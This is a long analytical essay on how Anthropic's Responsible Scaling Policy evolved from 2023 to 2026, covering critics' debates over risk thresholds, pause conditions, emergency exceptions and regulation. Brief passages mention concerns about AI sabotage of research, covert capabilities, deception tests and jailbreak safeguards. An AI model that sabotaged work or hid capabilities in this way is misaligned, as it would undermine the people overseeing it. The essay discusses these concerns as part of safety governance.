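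| List all the risks, using a systematic method | A few selected threats and no systematic search for others |
| Estimate how likely and how severe each risk is | Tests for some symptoms of a risk, with no estimate of the risk itself |
| Add protections until every risk is within the limit | Protections with no limit to aim for |
| Keep checking that the estimates hold and nothing is missing | Capability tests, which suit this step well |
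| Report to the people who bear the risk | In Anthropic's case, test results after release, when people have already borne much of the risk |

Campos used ISO 31000 as a minimum standard, though he conceded that it is weak. He said that most people working on European AI standards share this view, and that specialists in fields such as medical devices consider it extremely weak.

Campos ranked three failures as the most serious. The first was the lack of any stated level of acceptable risk. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could, with a model's help, develop a biological weapon about as effectively as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of people with such a degree could. Answering that requires knowing what probability of a given number of deaths the company would accept.

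The second failure was that companies claimed to scale responsibly without a process for finding the risks they had missed. Campos noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible, and that at Fukushima everything went wrong at once. He thought RSPs overlooked the danger of several capabilities acting together. The third failure was the emergency exception, which he believed nullified the commitments.

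Campos also claimed that nobody could rule out a 1% risk of extinction from ASL-3 models. He had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him how likely such a model was to cause human extinction each year, given how poorly developers could measure capabilities. He reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%, but did not say how many people he had asked. This is weak evidence for any particular figure, and other commenters thought ASL-3 models were almost certainly too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. But Campos only needed to show that Anthropic had not ruled out the risk, and Anthropic had published no estimate of its own.

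His recommendations went well beyond the new name he proposed:

- Companies should start from an existing framework, such as the version of ISO 31000 for AI, and add the best parts of RSPs to it. He thought Anthropic's safeguards and ARC Evals' technical tests were worth keeping.
- Each RSP should open by saying that it is a unilateral promise made during a race, and that the company cannot show that it is sufficient.
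- Companies should also publish the measures that they think would be sufficient. They could promise to follow these if every other large developer did the same under reliable enforcement.
- An independent body should choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate the dangers of an ASL-3 model. The panel would ask how likely each of five named states was to steal the model within a year, what might follow from a theft, and how likely a catastrophic accident was before the ASL-4 tests triggered. It would publish its methods, but could keep the most sensitive answers private.

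Hubinger found the critique frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, and thought the real disagreement was about how RSPs would affect later regulation.

### What a version with numbers would say

In March 2024, IAPS proposed thresholds of roughly the kind Campos wanted. It borrowed them from limits on "societal risk", the risk of single events that kill many people. In a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues, the maximum tolerable frequency for events killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the most lenient limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The Czech Republic used the strictest limit for hazardous facilities. Standard-setters generally call a risk "broadly acceptable" only when it is a hundred times lower than the maximum tolerable level.

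IAPS tentatively suggested that ASL-4 should start somewhere in the maximum range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower:

| Level | Most lenient starting point | Strictest starting point |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | 1 catastrophe in a million years | 1 in a trillion years |
| ASL-4 | 1 catastrophe in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 billion years |

These figures describe the risk from a model before any safeguards and include only catastrophes that would not have happened without AI. Under the lenient version, a model would need ASL-3 protections if it would otherwise add more than one catastrophe per million years. IAPS wanted proportionally lower limits for larger disasters. If the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 10 million.

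Anthropic's early guess for ASL-4 was much more permissive: AI would be the main source of national security risk in a major area. IAPS took this to mean that AI contributed as much risk as everything else. It cited Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate that, without AI, the annual chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1%. On that reading, AI could add almost 1 percentage point to the annual risk before reaching ASL-4, about a hundred times the most lenient limit in the survey.

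A threshold that depends on the background risk also changes whenever that risk does. If advances in biotechnology raised the background risk to 10% a year, AI could add another 10% before triggering ASL-4. If better defences lowered the background risk, a model could reach ASL-4 without AI becoming more dangerous. IAPS also feared that less scrupulous companies would choose whichever estimate of the background risk suited them. It therefore wanted limits on the absolute risk that AI adds.

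The proposal would be very hard to apply, because one in a million is only a ten-thousandth of the 1% background risk, and no experiment comparing people with and without a model could detect such a small difference. A company could stay below ASL-3 only by arguing that its model gave attackers practically no help, or by relying on expert guesses. IAPS accepted that very low probabilities are hard to measure, recommended qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers, and thought that a government or industry body should eventually set the standard. Even so, its comparison suggests that Anthropic's wording could permit far more risk than other industries accept.

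### Can anyone estimate these risks?

Campos answered the doubt about unprecedented events by pointing to nuclear power. In the 1970s, experts had too few accidents to work out how often reactors would fail, so people could believe what they liked. The industry turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each part of a system fails and combines the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires reactor designs to limit core damage to once in 10,000 years, and Campos cited about once in a million years for the best operating plants.

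The analogy holds only in part. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, and they understand how a reactor works. Campos himself stressed that nobody understands language models this way. Most of the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe have no measured failure rates.

But rough estimates can still settle some questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has a 10% chance of stealing a model in a given year and a 10% chance of then letting the weights leak, and that a leak has a 1% chance of leading to a biological catastrophe. The combined chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370. That range is too wide to show whether the company meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it shows that the company exceeds a limit of one in a million.

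Campos also thought that companies couldn't be held to account without numbers, because if something "unlikely" happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky. Numbers help less with this than he implied. Anthropic has had models under ASL-3 protections for about a year and a half. If the risk of extinction had been 5% a year, humanity would have had about a 93% chance of surviving that period, compared with over 99.9% if the risk had been 1 in 10,000 a year. Survival is therefore very weak evidence about which figure was right.

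Forecasts of more common events, such as jailbreaks or attempted thefts, would be much easier to check. Numbers also let people object in advance. If a company says it accepts a 1% risk, readers can argue that this is too high, which is hard to do if the company only calls the risk "unlikely".

Checking whether Anthropic had kept its promises mostly didn't require probabilities. Someone with access to the company's records could see whether it had tested a model on time, or had released one after experts got dangerous help from it. But nobody could check Anthropic's assumption that keeping these promises would keep the risk acceptably low.

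A commenter in the announcement thread pointed out that Anthropic had defined early signs of self-replication as passing its autonomy test. If testers failed to bring out a model's abilities, the model would be below the threshold by definition. The commenter wanted Anthropic to define the threshold by the underlying capabilities and to treat the tasks only as measurements of them.

### Reading the policy without trusting the company

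Mowshowitz agreed with Campos that RSPs were underspecified. He said he was evaluating Anthropic's policy as if he did not trust the company, because strangers might adopt the same text. He thought those strangers would be under great pressure and that the people with ultimate power over them would probably be untrustworthy. He accepted that a policy that worked only for a trustworthy company could still help, but said other companies and governments could not safely copy it.

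This is a fair test of a document that Anthropic wanted widely adopted. A company under pressure to release a model could interpret "substantially increase" however it liked. But numbers alone would not solve the problem, because the same company would estimate them.

Christiano thought outsiders would need suitable audits and red-teaming before they could be confident in Anthropic's security, but he didn't know of anyone who had worked out how to do these. He also wanted effective independent oversight of changes to the policy.

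Anthropic expected most changes to the policy to be incremental but set no limit on them. Christiano thought that requiring Anthropic to publish changes and get the board's approval would ensure it made them deliberately, which he considered much better than nothing. Mowshowitz wanted oversight only when a company weakened its commitments, even if this made companies more reluctant to make commitments.

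The Trust could not block a change, since Anthropic only had to consult it. Its formal power came from electing directors. A participant in the announcement thread noted that a large enough majority of investors could alter this arrangement, but knew of no public information about how large the majority had to be. In his later review under the announcement, Greenblatt doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check. By then the Trust had appointed one of the five directors, though it could have appointed three, and none of its three remaining members had technical expertise in AI.

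### The exception for a reckless rival

Anthropic's example of an extreme emergency was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful for the defence. These conditions are strict, but Anthropic introduced them with "such as", so they don't define what counts as an emergency. Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

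Campos called this kind of exception a "white knight clause", because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is good and its rivals are dangerous. He believed that some companies were safer than others, but that no company thinks of itself as the bad one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power.

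Campos was glad that Anthropic had included only a weakened version of the clause. He was more worried that ARC Evals was offering the clause as an option for everyone. A company that used it would have to justify doing so to state authorities, among others. Campos doubted that this requirement would deter anyone, because he thought a state that needed a private company to save the world was probably not paying much attention.

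Akash also listed the exception among the weaknesses of RSPs, but thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would break its policy if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz wanted companies to leave such clauses out. He thought a company that chose to race ahead unsafely should have to violate its own policy, admit it and accept the consequences, though he acknowledged that this could be the right choice in an extreme enough situation.

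Akash and Mowshowitz agreed that a company might have to abandon its policy, but disagreed about whether it should say so beforehand. With a written exception, readers know how far they can rely on the promise. But the exception also makes abandoning the policy easier to justify, because the company can point to a clause that allows it. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrow enough that the honesty outweighed this drawback, but the drawback grows as the exception widens.

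### What became of the wording

Later versions of the policy changed most of the disputed passages:

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse threshold | "Substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons | Much the same, limited to chemical and biological weapons |
| ASL-3 security | States cannot steal the weights "without significant expense" | "Highly protected" against most attackers, excluding states that target Anthropic | Existing protections maintained or improved |
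| Reckless rivals | Looser rules in an extreme emergency | Possibly weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | The strictest requirements apply only in certain competitive situations |
| Amendment | Board approval after consulting the Trust | Board approval in consultation with the Trust | Board approval in consultation with the Trust |

Anthropic never adopted the probability limits that Campos and IAPS wanted. In version 2.2, it wrote that its safeguards would reduce risks to "acceptable levels", but did not define them. It had also dropped more figures than the buffer and the other test numbers. In 2023 it had proposed fixing dangerous flaws in released models within, for example, half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Later it required only that they be fixed "promptly enough". Anthropic did add a new figure, that ASL-3 security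 would probably occupy 5–10% of employees, but this measures effort rather than risk.

By July 2026, Anthropic had removed the numbers even from its definition of a catastrophe. It replaced the figures of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage with a general reference to the most severe harms, such as existential threats.

In other respects the policy moved closer to Campos's model. Version 2.2 required a compelling case that Anthropic had not overlooked any threat posing a substantial risk. Version 3.4 requires the company's regular risk reports to explain how it identifies threats, analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. These requirements cover most of the steps in ISO 31000, but the policy still sets no numerical limit to compare the results with. Anthropic instead refers to a "strong argument" that the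 risk is contained. The headline claims in its August 2026 report still use words of degree, such as saying the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. Earlier, it had explicitly excluded from the standard only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state, and also the employees best placed to steal a model. It classed insiders as "sophisticated", and excluded them, if they had or could request access to the systems that process the weights.

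Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself. The weapons argument has a gap, because a single employee who stole and published the weights would give many people an unguarded model.

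The emergency exception became much wider. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. The exception no longer required that a catastrophe be imminent, that AI play a role in defending against it, or that Anthropic consult governments. Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government for regulation.

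In version 3.0, Anthropic made its strictest commitments depend on its competitors from the outset. Under the current text, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it believes that the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Campos had attacked reasoning close to this, but Anthropic stated it openly, as Akash had wanted.

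Anthropic now also requires both its board and the Trust to explicitly approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Trust can therefore stop Anthropic from relying on such a comparison, but Anthropic still only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy.

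## What would make Anthropic pause: the predictions and the record

An exception or a power to amend matters only if the rules would otherwise stop Anthropic from doing something it wants to do. In the autumn of 2023, reviewers disagreed about whether the training rules would ever have that effect.

Anthropic promised, in bold on the second page of its 2023 policy, to pause scaling, delay releasing new models, or do both whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level. Which of these it would do depended on its procedure for responding to test results.

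### What Anthropic would do when a test triggered

| What Anthropic finds | What it does | What lets it go on |
|---|---|---|
| The next level's containment measures are ready | Activates them | Nothing more; training continues |
| The measures are not ready | Pauses training and studies how dangerous the model is | The result of the study |
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level | Writes new tests | An update to the policy, approved by the board |
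| The model is close to the next level | Keeps training stopped | A definition of the next level, with its containment measures in place |
| The model passed the next level during training | Locks down the weights; the chief executive and security chief consider deleting them | Not stated; Anthropic investigates the failure and revises the policy |
| A released model was more capable than the tests had shown | Stops supplying new customers and checks existing uses for an emergency | In an emergency, the minimum extra safeguards for responsible service |

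A test counted as too cautious if the buffer between its trigger and the danger was larger than the intended sixfold. If a test triggered at an effective compute of 100 and Anthropic estimated in its study that the danger began at 2,000 instead of about 600, the company could write a harder test, get the board's approval and resume training. But Anthropic could not confidently predict the size of the buffer with its methods, so it would have struggled to tell 600 from 2,000.

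Mowshowitz worried that this step made an alarm too easy to take back, especially if a less careful company or a regulator copied the rule. But he also worried that if nobody could cancel an alarm, people would try not to set it off, for instance by designing tests that rarely trigger. He called this a hard problem and offered no solution. An outside check on the study would have helped, but the 2023 procedure did not require one at this level.

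He did not object to the rule that training stays stopped when the model really is close to the next level. But if a model had already passed that level, he wanted Anthropic to treat every later model as one level higher than its tests indicated, and ideally to stop all scaling until it knew exactly what had happened.

Mowshowitz's other objection was to the order of the emergency steps for a released model. He wanted the shutdown to come before the meeting. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. Mowshowitz would have gone back to the previous model and put up with angry customers, perhaps for only a few hours if the alarm turned out to be harmless.

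Mowshowitz's order is safer. Anthropic was relying on the buffer, which is only as reliable as the tests, in a situation where it had just learned that the tests had missed something.

### Two meanings of "a condition for stopping"

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Akash complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it resume. Hubinger replied that Akash could not have read the policy, and quoted its pause clause, its ASL-3 security and red-teaming commitments, and its definition of an ASL-3 model. Hubinger thought these conditions and safeguards were clear, but insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

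A reader of the exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum found the conditions clearer than Akash had suggested, but thought that only the definition of an ASL-3 model gave a specific condition for pausing. The reader also noticed that Hubinger had quoted nothing about how long a pause would last or how it would end. Anthropic's response procedure did explain that a pause would end when the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could not have said in advance how long it would last.

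Habryka agreed with Akash that Anthropic had specified no real conditions that would make it stop scaling. He argued that the security measures had nothing to do with how the models behaved, and that Anthropic could adopt them whenever it chose. To him, a pause meant that Anthropic wanted to continue but could not, and he could not imagine that happening. He compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research while training its next model. That promise was costly too, but he thought it would be misleading to call it a commitment to pause.

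The two sides were using the word "condition" differently. Under the 2023 policy, whether training continues depends on two facts:

| | Containment measures ready | Containment measures not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Test has triggered** | Continue | Pause |
| **Test has not triggered** | Continue | Continue |

Hubinger meant that the table contains a pause and that Anthropic had described when it would apply, while Habryka meant that Anthropic controls which column it is in. No test result leads to a pause in both columns, so once Anthropic's security was good enough, nothing it could learn about a model would make it pause. Akash's hypothetical rule, under which a high score on a test for deception stops scaling, is a condition in Habryka's sense because better security would not lift the pause.

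Another participant replied that this was the point, because a company that has its safeguards ready in time does not need to pause and so has a reason to prepare them early. A critic who shared Habryka's view accepted that definition of a conditional pause, but thought that if the standard was fairly easy to meet, talk of "concrete commitments" to pause would be misleading even if technically accurate.

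The critic suggested a plainer summary: Anthropic would not scale past models that substantially increased the risk of misuse, provided it could identify them, until it had better security and had published a definition of ASL-4. The critic pointed out that a blog post could satisfy the second requirement. The defender agreed that the summary was correct but still thought the commitments were concrete. Their remaining disagreement was about how hard the commitments would be to meet.

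The critic became less sure about this after seeing prediction market odds of 35% that the security commitments would cause a pause of at least a month. The critic still wanted something firmer, such as a minimum cost for a state to steal the model, verified by an independent group that would attack Anthropic's systems.

Habryka was right that Anthropic had not named any finding that would by itself stop training. But he made the choice of column sound too easy. Securing a company against hackers and industrial spies takes time, and a model might reach the threshold before that work is done. Anthropic would then have to pause even if it was willing to pay for every measure on the list.

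Mowshowitz traced the gap to the dangers Anthropic had in mind. If the main dangers are theft and misuse, tight security and strict rules on release are enough, and no model is too dangerous to train. He thought this was reasonable for ASL-2 but doubtful for ASL-3, where testing a model might itself be risky because people would read its output and act on it. For ASL-4, he would have worried about training itself.

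### The predictions

Anthropic could not simply decide to meet the standard for release, as it could with the standard for training. Its experts had to attack the model and fail, and whether they failed would depend partly on the model. Mowshowitz therefore thought the limits on release had "teeth" and the limits on training did not. Habryka also accepted that the release measures were real, but thought that little of the risk came from releasing models.

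The reviewers and the company made predictions about four things that the policy might constrain:

| What might be constrained | Prediction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No finding about a model would stop it | Akash and Habryka |
| Training | It would pause only for security measures that Anthropic could adopt at any time | Mowshowitz |
| Training | 35% chance of a pause of at least a month | A prediction market |
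| Release | Anthropic would release a model only when specified tests allowed it | Mowshowitz |
| Training and release | The ASL-3 commitments would be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two | Anthropic |
| Security spending | Meeting ASL-3 would take substantial effort, investment and planning | Anthropic |
| Security spending | The threat of a pause would make the company prepare early | A defender in the comments |
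| Rivals' behaviour | Companies would improve on one another's policies in a "race to the top" | Dario Amodei |
| Rivals' behaviour | Careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead | ARC Evals, as a risk to guard against |

### What happened when ASL-3 arrived

Anthropic's forecast was right about the date. It activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, twenty months after publishing the policy.

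It was also right about the difficulty, at least for the safeguards on release. The best evidence is Karnofsky's account from February 2026. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption and joined full-time in January 2025. He believed that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak on the subjects it was most worried about. Researchers had worked on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy required robust protection.

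The classifiers also needed work from other teams, which had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and inexpensive to run, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Staff also had to handle complaints about blocked requests that were harmless, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky thought the policy helped because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal, and because the Responsible Scaling Officer could coordinate the work.

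Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky later heard colleagues object to weakening a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next update. He was still unsure whether protecting a few subjects so heavily had been worth the effort.

Karnofsky had promoted such policies since 2023, so he had a reason to look for successes. But he praised the old policy while defending the removal of its pause commitment, which makes his praise more credible. His account supports the defender's prediction that the policy would get the company to prepare early.

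He was less positive about security. The policy had led Anthropic to expand its security work, concentrate on protecting model weights and restrict how much data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, the restriction makes them harder to steal. He thought the expansion was good, but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from ordinary improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.

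Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to prevent skilled employees who were authorised to use the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and Karnofsky believed Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the data restrictions. Version 2.2, adopted the same month, settled the question by narrowing the standard to the less demanding reading.

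It is much less clear that the constraints were binding. In his account, Karnofsky mentions no training run or release that the ASL-3 requirements delayed, and he did not think the old policy had made people sacrifice every other objective to safety. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the new protections already in place. A conditional pause is supposed to work this way when a company prepares in time, but a company that adjusted its standard to fit the protections it had ready would also avoid a delay.

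Anthropic built release protections that it would probably not have built without the policy, but it relaxed its security standard just before applying it. This fits Mowshowitz's prediction fairly well, because the rules on releasing a model seem to have changed what the company did more than the rules on holding one.

By then Anthropic had also changed its plan for what to do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. In version 2.2, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which allowed temporary measures, whereas the 2023 procedure had begun with a pause in training.

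The activation also exposed a problem that neither side had emphasised in 2023. The original procedure assumed that Anthropic could find out whether a model was close to being dangerous. Anthropic activated the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much more work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this situation a "grey zone" and thought a company might remain in it for a long time.

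### Greenblatt's complaint about the presentation

While ASL-4 was still undefined, Greenblatt wrote the later review in which he called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading. He was responding to its statement that the policy implicitly required a temporary pause if scaling outstripped the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Greenblatt thought that this might be technically true. But people had taken it to mean that Anthropic would stay paused until its safeguards were good enough, and he did not expect that to happen. He gave three reasons:

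- Anthropic could revise the policy to require less, so it had to pause only until it changed the rules.
- It had made no commitments for ASL-4, the level at which he thought existential risks became plausible, and nothing in its procedures guaranteed that the eventual safeguards would be sufficient.
- It had described the ASL-3 protections vaguely and had not required a credible, independent analysis of the remaining risk.

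He predicted that if Anthropic built AI that could replace all human intellectual work, it would fail to give reasonable assurance that the AI was safe. He also thought many employees had not considered this possibility and that they expected the company to be far more cautious than it plausibly would be.

Greenblatt predicted that Anthropic would continue rather than pause, and he thought this would probably be good overall because he tentatively considered the company more responsible than its rivals. But he wanted it to be honest about the choice. For example, Anthropic could say that its commitments described what a responsible developer would do if it could follow them and still compete. He also suggested that its leaders tell employees how likely they were to abandon the commitments in order to keep up with other companies.

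He thought it was fair to object that such honesty would damage Anthropic's business and help worse companies. But he thought Anthropic could at least avoid misleading statements and properly inform the employees who were relying on what it said when choosing where to work.

### How version 3.0 changed the pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic did much of what Greenblatt had suggested, changing both the commitment and its description. In version 3.0, it replaced its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations. It also added a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for its own safety work.

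Karnofsky called this the biggest change in version 3.0, and took significant responsibility for it. He had begun pushing for it in February 2025, three months before the ASL-3 activation. His main reasons were:

- **The required security was out of reach.** Waiting for protection against states could have meant pausing for years.
- **A pause might not persuade anyone.** In the grey zone, Anthropic could not show that the danger was real, so it would look alarmist.
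- **Rivals would benefit.** He believed that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and might find it easier to raise money and hire.
- **Nobody could write the right condition in advance.** He thought that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but they depended on politics and on the evidence available at the time.

The first reason bears on the 2023 dispute because Habryka had assumed that Anthropic could always carry out its list of security measures and continue. That was roughly correct for ASL-3. But the company could not achieve the security that people inside it expected to need at the next level, so the old rule could eventually have caused the kind of pause that Habryka could not imagine. Anthropic removed the rule before that happened, as Greenblatt had warned it could.

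Karnofsky also said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had mainly wanted to give companies an urgent reason to work on safeguards, test ideas that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. A commenter on LessWrong compared this with Karnofsky's own 2024 definition of if-then commitments, which included delaying development if necessary. The commenter admitted that the definition did not explicitly mention a company pausing alone, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other companies were not delaying.

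The 2023 policy supports the commenter. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's policy had always included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a good description of the advice from ARC Evals, which he had helped develop, but a poor one of version 1.0, whose exception was for extreme emergencies and did not cover ordinary competition. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and wished the original policy had not given that impression so strongly.

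Others attacked the new terms. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, published anonymously, called the old pause clause the only part of the policy with real force. It objected that under the new version Anthropic's own leaders would judge both whether the company was ahead and whether the danger was "material". That objection is fair, but the paper was wrong to say that the old clause had required no judgement. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic's staff would also have decided whether a test had been too cautious and whether the safeguards were good enough. The old clause was still stronger, because a pause did not depend on what competitors were doing.

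Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy and using an exception. He rejected this partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for what they could achieve and one for what would make the risk low. He also expected that invoking an exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies to drop inconvenient commitments. Revising the policy in advance could have the same effect, and Williams and Freund feared that others would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still preferred that the company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it would not keep.

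It is uncertain whether the roadmap can replace the threat of a pause. Karnofsky thought that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would still push people to meet its goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports one early success. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. It was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and did so on 6 October with an automated system. This shows that Anthropic can meet a goal without the threat of a pause in training, but the company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

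Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has the same main parts as version 3.0. Anthropic's commitments related to competitors are still in an appendix.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic has since held back training and release. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported.

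*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an explanation from Amodei that closely resembles the reasoning behind the 2023 pause clause. He said Anthropic waited because it had decided that training the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had. He also said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

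Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

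The delay was longer than the month in the prediction market's question, but it is weak evidence that the 2023 policy or its successor constrained training. Techkoll reported that Anthropic had activated part of its current policy by 19 November, but neither Nolan nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, connected this with the delay. Amodei presented the delay as proactive.

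Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. Anthropic did slow down on its own, but apparently because its leaders thought it wise at the time, so the slowdown does not refute him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

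The episode does count against one part of Habryka's argument. Anthropic wanted to train its next model but had to wait to bring its security and alignment up to the standard it had chosen. His deeper objection still applies, because the company chose the standard and can decide when it has met it. Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

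## Whether the policy would help or hinder regulation

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic set its own standard, judged whether it had met that standard, and could rewrite it. A government could take away all three powers, so several reviewers assessed the policy largely by its likely effect on legislation. The policy might show lawmakers what a binding rule could look like and that a company could operate under one, but it might also convince them that AI companies already had the risks under control.

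Almost everyone in the dispute wanted binding rules, but they disagreed about whether RSPs would help bring them about. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

### The case that it would help

Christiano did not think voluntary action could be enough. He expected that some developers would never adopt an RSP and that nobody would adequately oversee the ones that did. He also thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to offer. In his view, a competent state would already be regulating, perhaps by requiring better security or better tests before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones, or by limiting how fast training compute could grow.

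Christiano expected RSPs to help bring about regulation. Regulators could point to what companies already did to justify a requirement, and companies would develop the procedures and experience that a law would depend on. Each published policy would also make it more normal to say that serious precautions might be necessary. He wanted critics to use the policies' failings as arguments for stricter law.

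METR similarly hoped that several developers would soon have policies they had tested in practice, and that governments could then learn from those policies and hire the people who had run them. It did not expect governments to copy the companies' standards, since outsiders would probably want higher ones.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argued that if 80% of companies have committed to a safety standard and the other 20% are charging ahead recklessly, the solution is obvious and governments are very good at imposing it. He had seen more progress from approaching companies first, but saw no reason not to approach governments at the same time.

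Whether RSPs would help or hinder regulation depends on what governments would have done without them. Christiano said that he was not a policy expert and that his impression came partly from talking to people who were. He mostly advocated RSPs where he thought the likely alternative was less action. His case would have been much weaker if the alternative had been a strong law.

### Karnofsky's compromise

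Karnofsky wrote *We're Not Ready* because people kept asking whether he supported a pause. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. If everyone had shared his views, the world would have halted work on making general AI systems more capable and backed the halt with regulation. The halt would have covered large training runs, the most useful chips and the most important algorithms, and it might have lasted for decades.

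He was less sure about campaigning for this, because the campaign might produce only a partial pause. A temporary ban on large training runs, for example, might leave companies free to stockpile chips and improve their algorithms. Progress could then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He gave two examples of how he would judge a partial pause, with little confidence in either judgement:

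- He would probably welcome an American law that capped training runs at about their current size until there was a convincing way to bound the risks, even if enforcement was weak at first.
- He would oppose a pause by executive order if the next administration was likely to reverse it, enforcement was patchy, and chips and algorithms kept improving.

Karnofsky liked RSPs as a "robustly good compromise". He thought they should be acceptable to people who considered the danger far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead of other countries. These groups would not support an immediate pause, but they might agree that some conditions would justify one. He thought agreeing on the need to prepare for a pause was the most valuable step, because people could revise the conditions later.

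The main danger he saw was that people would treat RSPs as sufficient. Governments might then decline to regulate, or might write the companies' policies into law and do nothing more. He considered this risk fairly low. If there was strong political support for stricter rules, he expected governments to treat the industry's policies as a minimum. Without that support, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a major improvement on having no standard.

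Some readers thought he was too pessimistic about a full pause. One pointed to surveys in which the public seemed fairly willing to support a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would last once people knew the details. A pause of more than ten years would have to include hardware, this reader argued, which would probably mean dismantling companies such as Nvidia, with huge job losses and a large fall in the stock market.

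### The case that it would hinder

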